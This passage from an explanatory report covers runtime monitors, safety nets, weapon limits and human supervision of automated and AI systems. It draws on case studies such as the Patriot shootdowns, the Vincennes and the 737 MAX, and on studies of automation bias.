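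*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) recommends channels that use different algorithms or sensors. Two cameras can both fail to detect the runway in the same fog, whereas a camera and satellite navigation have few causes of failure in common. Likewise, a monitor trained on the same data as the detector may catch 90% of errors on average but miss most of them in conditions that the data left out.

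### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Collision-avoidance networks allow a more direct safeguard, a small correcting table that Christensen and colleagues call a safety net. To build one for HCAS and VCAS, they compare the network's advisory with the full table's at every grid point and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the software rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

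The sizes of the plain tables below are calculated from the number of grid points.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points on the stored list | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Network and list together | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Plain table, one byte per advisory | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A safety net only has to return one advisory for each grid point, so a plain table could do the same job in less space. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but a plain table could store two advisories in each byte and take up about 17 MiB.

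The method may still save space in a full-size system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, but they caution against using their current sizes to predict how large a safety net for such a system would be.

A safety net also needs a complete and correct table. The safety net's guarantee covers only the table's grid points. HCAS uses 32 distances to cover 56,000 feet, so rounding to a grid point can shift the intruder's position by hundreds of feet. The original systems avoid this by interpolating between neighbouring points. Runway detectors have no table, so designers can't build safety nets for them.

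### Letting the backup use the network's output

Designers usually don't let the trusted backup use the AI's outputs, so that one error can't affect both the AI and the backup. Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule for self-driving cars. It is named after Simplex, an earlier runtime assurance design unrelated to the simplex algorithm used in verification.

In the earlier version, a simple backup program looks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can prove that this program detects any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. If the car's neural network misses an obstacle, the backup program brakes the car to a full stop. But the program has no information about where the lanes are, so it also stops for parked cars in the next lane.

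The new version lets the backup use the network's lane detection. It brakes hard for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those farther away. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee under several conditions:

- Lane detection must be correct and must not depend on the obstacle detector, or the other way round.
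- Obstacles must stand still or move away from the car.
- The sensors must work, and the car must stay below a calculated safe speed.

In simulation, the researchers made the network miss an obstacle in the next lane and ran each design ten times. The car finished its route once with the old backup and seven times with the new one. There were no collisions, but this is weak evidence of safety because the car with no backup didn't hit the obstacle either. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car with no backup crashed in all ten runs, and either backup stopped it every time.

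These tests did not include wrong lane detection, which is the main new danger. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show how much it could raise the accident risk. Suppose the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Suppose also that the lane error alone has a 10% chance of causing an accident, the missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing one if the backup doesn't react, and the lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the new backup. The accident risk would be 10% with the old backup, about 51% with the new one, and 91% with no backup.

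Bansal and colleagues say that neither design's guarantee covers the case where both detectors fail, and they describe the added risk as marginal. That may be true if joint failures are very rare. However, both outputs in their test came from a single end-to-end network using the same camera and lidar. Glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once, even if neither output feeds into the other. The design is therefore more convincing when lane positions come from a separate source, such as a detailed map.

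### Limits built into weapons

A weapon can also have limits that apply regardless of how confident its recognition model is, such as the time and area limits that the US directive calls for. How well a limit works depends on the component that enforces it.

| Limit | How the weapon can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Compares its position with a map | Jamming or errors in navigation |
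| Time | Uses a clock | The scene may change before time runs out |
| Number of engagements | Uses a counter | One attack can kill many people |
| Target type | Usually relies on the recognition model | The model may be wrong |

The first three limits need only simple software that engineers can test thoroughly. They act like the trusted part of a runtime assurance system. A limit on target type is weaker because the error that produces a wrong "target" label can also make a forbidden target look permitted. A different sensor can help, for instance by confirming that a supposed air-defence vehicle is transmitting radar signals.

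A cap on engagements is particularly useful because it works even if the estimated error rate is wrong. Suppose a group of drones carries 20 munitions, and tests suggest that 1% of attacks will hit the wrong object. Commanders would expect 0.2 wrong attacks if the drones used all 20 munitions, but ten if the enemy's decoys raised the error rate to 50%. If the drones must stop after three attacks until an operator reviews the results, at most three attacks can go wrong before someone has a chance to notice the problem.

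Area and time limits have to be set together, because an area that was empty at launch may not stay empty. A civilian car at 50 kilometres per hour can travel more than eight kilometres in ten minutes. The boundary also needs a margin for navigation errors. If a drone's position estimate could be wrong by 200 metres after satellite signals fail, the drone should stay at least 200 metres inside the permitted area.

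### When stopping is also dangerous

Unlike a car on an empty road, an aircraft in flight can't fall back on stopping, so designers need a fallback for each phase of flight. If a runway detector fails several kilometres out, there is time to climb away or use another landing aid. If it fails just above the runway, the aircraft may still be able to climb away, but it may touch the ground first. The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work.

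Holding fire can also lead to deaths. Suppose a ship's missile defence uses the monitor from the earlier example, with "reject" meaning "do not fire". Over 10,000 engagements, the monitor would prevent 18 wrong attacks but also block about 100 correct ones. If 40% of the missiles the defence doesn't engage hit the ship, the monitor would lead to about 40 hits. A monitor that makes a landing aid safer could therefore put a ship's crew in much more danger.

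After a rejection, the ship could switch to a simpler rule based on radar, such as firing only at objects that approach fast and low from a direction with no civilian traffic. This would stop some of the missiles without relying on the suspect model. The ship could also alert an operator, but only if the operator has enough time to understand the situation and act.

If a small attack drone's monitor rejects a target over a town and jamming cuts the radio link, breaking off the attack is usually right. But the drone still carries explosives and may have only a few minutes of power left. It could disarm itself and fly to an empty area chosen before launch, although it might injure someone there or fall into enemy hands. The commander has to choose between these risks before the mission, because nobody can send the drone instructions once it has lost contact.

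## Designing the supervisor's job

Many of the safeguards described so far end by handing the problem to a person. For example, a monitor rejects an output and alerts the pilot, or a drone prompts its operator for a new decision. The person can prevent harm only if five conditions are met.

| Need | What it means | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person can notice, understand and act before the harm occurs | The operator needs ten seconds and has six |
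| Independent information | At least one source does not share the machine's error | A second screen shows the same wrong label |
| Authority | Orders allow the person to overrule the machine | The operator must first ask a headquarters that doesn't answer |
| A working control | The available action stops the harm and leaves the person able to carry on | A switch stops the automation but also disables a control the pilot needs |
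| Practice | The person has handled similar failures, including unexpected ones | Every alarm in training was real |

A design has to meet all five of these needs. An operator with a full minute and a perfect stop button will probably still fire if the only screen wrongly shows a missile. A legal phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" becomes testable once designers have specified all five for a particular weapon.

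### A time budget for air defence

A radar track is the series of positions that a radar assigns to one object. Suppose a track approaches a ship at 300 metres per second. The system classifies it at 30 kilometres, and the crew must decide by 10 kilometres so that an interceptor still has time to reach it. The crew and the system together have:

20,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 67 seconds

Processing and display take 20 seconds, which leaves the operator 47 seconds to respond. If five tracks arrive together, one operator has about 9 seconds for each. In that time the operator has to find the track on the screen, read its height and speed, compare it with another source, decide and press a button. A radio call asking an aircraft to identify itself could take all 9 seconds.

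Small changes to the design alter this figure considerably:

| Case | Seconds for each track |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 9 |
| Classification at 40 km | 16 |
| Processing and display cut to 10 seconds | 11 |
| Two operators who split the tracks evenly | 19 |
| Tracks closing at 600 m/s | Less than 3 |

Doubling the speed cuts the time per track by more than two thirds, because processing and display still take 20 seconds. Classifying at 40 kilometres helps only if the system is about as accurate at that range.

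Dividing the time equally is also optimistic, since operators lose time whenever they switch between tracks. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can check only two of the five tracks, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the system fires at the other three.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 track in 100 is hostile, and that the system flags 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of all others. Out of 10,000 tracks:

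| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 |
| Not hostile | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. An operator who has worked with this system for a month has good reason to doubt each alarm and may dismiss a real one. An operator who has just finished exercises in which every alarm was real may believe them all.

Suppose a stricter threshold flags 80% of hostile tracks and 0.5% of the others. The operator then gets about 130 alarms, of which 62% are correct, but the system misses 20 hostile tracks, up from 5. This could be a good trade if the ship has other defences, but a bad one otherwise.

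A second source of information can do better. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers an electronic query with a code. If these replies rule out 90% of the false alarms and no enemy can fake a reply, about 66% of the remaining alarms are right and the system misses no more hostile tracks than before. However, a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is in more danger, because the operator has learned to trust the remaining alarms.

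The display should show the evidence behind an alarm as well as the label. A red missile symbol looks the same whether the probability that the missile is real is 16% or 99%. A better display might show that the track's speed and descent match a missile's, that the track has not answered the IFF query, and that about one in six similar alarms has been real. It should also put the tracks with the least time left to respond at the top, since an operator with 9 seconds can't search for them.

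### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, a US ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's rule-based classification compared each track's flight path and other features with criteria that engineers had programmed.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

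The computer's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

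The crew lacked independent information. The missing reply may have looked like confirmation of the missile symbol, but it was already one of the inputs the computer had used to select that symbol. Counting it again made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew had about a minute and might have been able to wait, but their training did not encourage it. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

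On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second check like this adds little safety if the battery and the command centre rely on the same track data.

False alarms were especially likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. At those proportions, only about one in 240 alarms from the invented system above would have been right. Patriot did much better, shooting down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 flights. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, notes that US units made only 11 engagements,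 so 18% of them hit a friendly aircraft. The rate per engagement is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire.

Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully fix this, and information about it did not reach the operators' training. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

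The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but it also recognised that a heavy missile attack might leave time only for automatic operation. Patriot had also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused any damage. One compromise would be to allow automatic fire only when there are too many incoming tracks for the crew to check. This would be safer than allowing it against all ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else, which would not have saved the F/A-18 because Patriot had labelled it a ballistic missile.

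### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system, which was conventional software, tracked the airliner correctly but could not identify types of aircraft. The crew had to do this themselves, and they mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

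The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives this timeline:

| Time before the decision to fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes 5 seconds | The ship detects the aircraft |
| About 4 minutes | The captain learns of a possible threat |
| Less than 1 minute | The captain's actual decision window begins |
| 20 to 30 seconds | A crew member first reports that the aircraft is descending |

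Early in the flight, an operator picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only once. The operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow a moving aircraft, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, which both civil and military flights used. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but it remained labeled as an F-14.

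The crew could have discovered that the report of a descent was wrong. The console of the crew member who made the report would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily. The officer who passed the report to the captain did not check the altitude on the console in front of them. The captain was fighting several small boats and had set the large display to follow them. That display couldn't show live altitude for any track.

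The crew had little time, but independent information was available at a glance. They had no display or routine that put it before the captain. Reading the altitude aloud from a second console would have taken a few seconds. The ship had also lost a possible check when the captain moved the most experienced air-defence officer to another post and a replacement who had only trained on the job took over.

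Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it had probably not settled the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought it may have been pivotal. Both defended the captain. They were judging their own service's conduct, so their views on blame deserve more caution than the ship's recorded data.

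Crowe nevertheless recommended adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large display and separating vital information from the rest. Both changes were inexpensive and would improve the display no matter who was right.

Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, according to Janes, the US cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, and both crew members survived. That early report gives no cause, so it isn't evidence against any particular display or procedure.

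### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was rule-based flight-control software. It monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If a sensor showed too high an angle during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

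On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes what the crew faced. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

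The crew asked an air traffic controller for an independent reading of their altitude, but the controller's screen only repeats the altitude that the aircraft transmits, according to KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator. An alert that should have warned them that the two angle sensors disagreed was not working. By the end, a pilot had to pull on the control column with 103 pounds of force, enough to lift about 47 kilograms, and could not maintain altitude.

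A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. According to a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot riding in a spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Not having to fly the aircraft probably helped the third pilot. The captain's maintenance entry listed several warnings but left out the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

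By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, pilots had received instructions about the switches that stop MCAS. The crew apparently used them, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down. The switches also disabled the electric control that pilots normally use to move the stabiliser back, which the crew needed to recover. Flight data suggest that the crew restored the power shortly before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

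Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false MCAS command. To test this in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other alerts that a real failure would set off. CBS News reports that Boeing assumed a response time of about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

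This assumption affected the whole safety assessment. Boeing classed the failure as "major", but it is catastrophic if pilots can't respond in time. Under that classification, the failure's permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower, and the design could not have relied on one sensor. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as safety issues.

KNKT adds that test pilots usually have exceptional skill and experience, and recommends designs with more tolerance for ordinary pilots. A developer should therefore base the time limit on the slower responders. If half of all crews respond within 5 seconds but one in twenty needs 15, the aircraft must stay recoverable for at least 15 seconds, and longer if a failure to respond would be catastrophic.

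### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit the area of a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed many children. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), published in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, cites Bloomberg for a toll of at least 123 children. AI's role in the strike is much less certain.

Pentagon investigators blamed the attack on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to US media reports summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

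The reports also say that some staff at Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines battlefield intelligence. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

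These claims come from unnamed officials, not a published investigation. The Chinese and Ukrainian articles probably draw on the same Bloomberg report, so they don't confirm each other. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reports that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that its results had not been released. As of the September reports, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

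The public evidence doesn't establish whether Maven recommended the site, what it displayed about the school or how long anyone had to check. The strike therefore can't be counted as a known error by a target-recognition model. A person using paper files could have attacked the same site if the files were equally out of date.

If the officials' account is correct, supervision failed mainly for lack of independent information, and confusion over who should look for it made the problem worse. The staff expected the software to find old data, while its maker considered this someone else's job. A targeting display could show the date of the latest evidence for a site's military use, and a written rule could require a named analyst to check recent images before a strike. The date could have prompted someone to look, though it would not have revealed the school by itself. The 2019 record would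 have helped only if that person could also search the separate system.

### Approving, vetoing or setting limits

Designers can have a supervisor approve each action, watch the machine and veto actions, or set limits in advance and let the machine act within them. Just Security matches the first two roles to the common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". The most important difference is that when the supervisor does nothing, a machine that needs approval does not act, but a machine in either of the other two arrangements can.

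| Role | If the person does nothing | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The machine does not act | A few decisions where waiting is fairly safe, such as a planned strike on a building | Approval can become a habit |
| Supervising with a veto | The machine acts | Fast attacks where delay is deadly and few civilians are near | A distracted supervisor stops nothing |
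| Setting limits in advance | The machine acts within the limits | Tasks with no time or radio link for a decision | The scene can change after launch |

Suppose the operator has no time to review 118 of the 590 alarms described earlier, and that these contain the usual mix of 19 hostile tracks and 99 others. If the system needs approval to fire, the 19 hostile tracks get through. If it fires unless the operator vetoes it, it fires at the 99 tracks that are not hostile as well as the 19 that are. The veto therefore does less total harm only if letting one hostile track through is more than about five times as bad as firing at one that isn't hostile.

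That condition is easily met on a ship far from civil air traffic, where most false alarms may be birds or decoys, but the arrangement would be very hard to justify near a busy airport. The same ship may therefore need to change its arrangement as it moves, and the crew should know which setting is active without searching for it.

Designers should choose the arrangement based on the busiest minute, not the average hour. If the 590 alarms were spread evenly over ten hours and each took 20 seconds to check, one operator would spend about 20 minutes of each hour on them, so approval would be practical. But if alarms come in groups of five with 47 seconds to decide, the same operator can check only two from each group.

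A supervisor also needs a working link to veto an attack. Just Security describes the Russian V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can operate where radio control is impossible. Nobody can veto an attack after the signal is lost, so any protection must come from limits on area, time and target that the commander sets beforehand. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, an operator flew the drone and selected the target, then gave up control only for the final dive, when the drone could keep following that target without a link.

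In aviation, the pilot's role depends on how quickly the system must act. A pilot can approve a change of route, because waiting a minute rarely causes harm. During an automatic landing, the pilot supervises and can take over. The F-16's automatic recovery from a dive can't wait for approval, so its safety depends on limits that engineers tested in advance.

### Alerts, explanation, override and recovery

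Civil rules already cover much of what supervisors need from an interface. The NTSB quotes a US regulation under which an alert must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appear at once. Another regulation requires that pilots can counter a failed automatic control system by switching it off or moving the controls normally, without exceptional skill or strength. Both rules existed before the 737 MAX, but its accidents show that they achieve little when a manufacturer tests compliance using the wrong assumptions about pilots. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking those assumptions.

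EASA's *Concept Paper* adds guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Its human-factors chapter covers explanations during operation, human-AI teaming, the style of the interface, and the management of errors and failures. EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives and not as definitive or detailed guidance, so developers still have to turn these subjects into requirements. For a runway detector that steers the autopilot, they might write:

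| Subject | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Alerts | When the detector fails, one alert names it as the source and tells the pilot what to do first |
| Explanation | The display shows which runway the detector has found and whether satellite navigation agrees |
| Override | Moving the controls with normal force disconnects the autopilot, which never reconnects by itself |
| Recovery | The autopilot hands over a stable aircraft that is already climbing away |

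An explanation is useful if it helps the pilot find an error in the time available. A coloured map of the pixels that influenced the network may help an engineer after the flight, but a pilot close to the ground has no time to interpret it. The map also comes from the same image and network as the box it explains, so it can make a wrong answer look convincing. A warning that the network's output disagrees with satellite navigation is quicker to understand and uses a separate source.

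Requirements for override and recovery should also specify times and heights. If a pilot takes ten seconds to understand an alert and take control, an aircraft on a 3-degree descent at 75 metres per second loses about 39 metres in that time. If the alert comes at a height of 30 metres, the aircraft will reach the ground before the pilot is ready. Below a set height, the autopilot should therefore begin climbing at once, using sensors other than the failed camera system, and hand over control afterwards. That height should include a margin for slower pilots and for the climb itself.

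## Measuring whether human supervision works

A clear alert and a working stop button give a person the chance to correct a machine. To find out whether people use that chance, developers have to give them a machine that sometimes errs and record how they respond. In such experiments, people often accept wrong advice even when the correct answer is on the same screen, and they also reject some correct advice.

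### What to measure

Each time a machine gives an output and a person responds to it, there are four possible results:

| | Person accepts the output | Person overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct use | Undue distrust |
| Machine is wrong | Automation bias | Successful catch |

A trial should report how many of the machine's errors the person catches and how many of its correct outputs the person overrules. Either figure alone can mislead, since an operator who rejects every output catches every error. Testers also need to measure response times, because a correction is useless after the missile has launched. They should compare the combined performance of the person and machine against the performance of each alone.

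Suppose a target-recognition aid misses 50 of 1,000 vehicles, or 5%, and an operator searching without it misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the operator overlooks only 5 of the aid's 50 misses, so together they miss 0.5%. But if the operator catches only 30% of the aid's misses, together they miss 35 vehicles, or 3.5%, which is seven times as many. If the operator also wrongly dismisses 2% of the 950 vehicles the aid found, they lose another 19, for a total of 5.4%, more than the aid would miss alone.

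If operators catch only 15 of the 50 vehicles that the aid misses (30%), there are two possible causes. The netting that hides the vehicles from the aid may also hide them from the operators, or the operators may have stopped looking carefully because the aid usually finds everything. Testers can find out which by asking other operators to search the same images without the aid. If they find 40 of the 50, the aid is making its users less watchful, and a new display or better training may help. If they also find only 15, the vehicles are hard to see, and the system probably needs another sensor.

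Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested airline pilots in computerised cockpits, describe automation bias as using a machine's cues in place of a careful search for information. It takes two forms. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the machine gave no warning of. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

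### Wrong advice in the cockpit simulator

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in work for NASA. *Automation* describes her experiment, in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

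Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%).

The aid still raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. However, the aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students improved on it by less than one correct response. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong. An evaluator who saw only the rise in the score would conclude that the combination worked well, even though the students barely improved on the aid.

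The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they use it.

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

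### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military task with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at drawings of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

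People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. Those with somewhat more did so 25% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. A more useful result is that, among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background made more accurate decisions to switch, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

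In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and analysed right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier drawings, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower mainly because they are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

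The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is unclear. Cadets study military technology and learn to work with AI, which may make them more careful. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that advantage. They took the survey three years after the public did, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

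Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45% of rounds in both groups. This figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin, because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched to match it. They analysed about as many rounds as all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce, so they seem to have included people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A supervision trial should count a rejection only when the person and the machine disagree.

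The design also couldn't measure omission errors, in which a person misses an aircraft because the system didn't flag it, since participants were always given a specific aircraft to judge.

### Do trained operators do better?

Experts might resist wrong advice because they can judge a case for themselves, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 studies of AI aids and found that researchers disagree on whether experts in a field show automation bias at all. They say one of the main problems is too little testing with the intended users.

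*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from intended users, 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. An aid circled possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The aid's error rates were similar to those of systems in service.

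The operators accepted 21 to 27% of the aid's wrong circles and rejected 17 to 22% of the right ones, so they sometimes trusted it too much and sometimes too little. When rested, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the aid and 78.7% without it, and raised about as many false alarms either way. On these results, the aid helped rested operators little or not at all. The aid's accuracy is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators did better or worse than the aid would have done alone.

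Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for 24 hours. In the last session they still found 78.3% of the targets, and they finished in 73 minutes instead of 103. But their confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. That could be dangerous in service, where these ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate. None of the operators worked without the aid while exhausted, so the experiment can't show whether the aid protected them from fatigue. Each session had only five main targets, so any one operator's score is very rough.

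A study of radiologists provides stronger evidence that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

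Preliminary studies of newer AI aids are often too small to show whether human supervision works. For example, *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) evaluated a language-model assistant with eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. If eight pilots each faced one planted error and all caught it, the true catch rate could still be as low as 69%.

The conditions of an experiment also affect how watchful people are. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft-identification task and 30% of the time in the later part of the mammogram test. Anyone who notices that many errors will check more often. A good aid in service may be wrong once in a thousand cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when no machine is involved.

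Gradual failures are even harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people could report that an aid was getting worse. They were less likely to report a small decline if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%.

Excessive distrust may be the more common problem in other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much. In its own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI, while it misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when it could have. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expect a machine to be perfect and are disappointed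 when they see it make a mistake. Some distrust is justified, since earlier research suggests that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable can be worse than none.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a cockpit or a weapon. Students probably check less well than trained crews, but frequent errors and a short session probably make everyone check more than they would in service. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given system. Developers therefore have to measure how many errors their operators catch, and can't assume it will be 90% because the operators are professionals, or only 35% because students caught that many.

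### Which remedies work

Some evidence supports training people about the bias itself. In Skitka's next experiment, 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs, and some of them learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Those students still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. The training had no detectable effect on omission errors.

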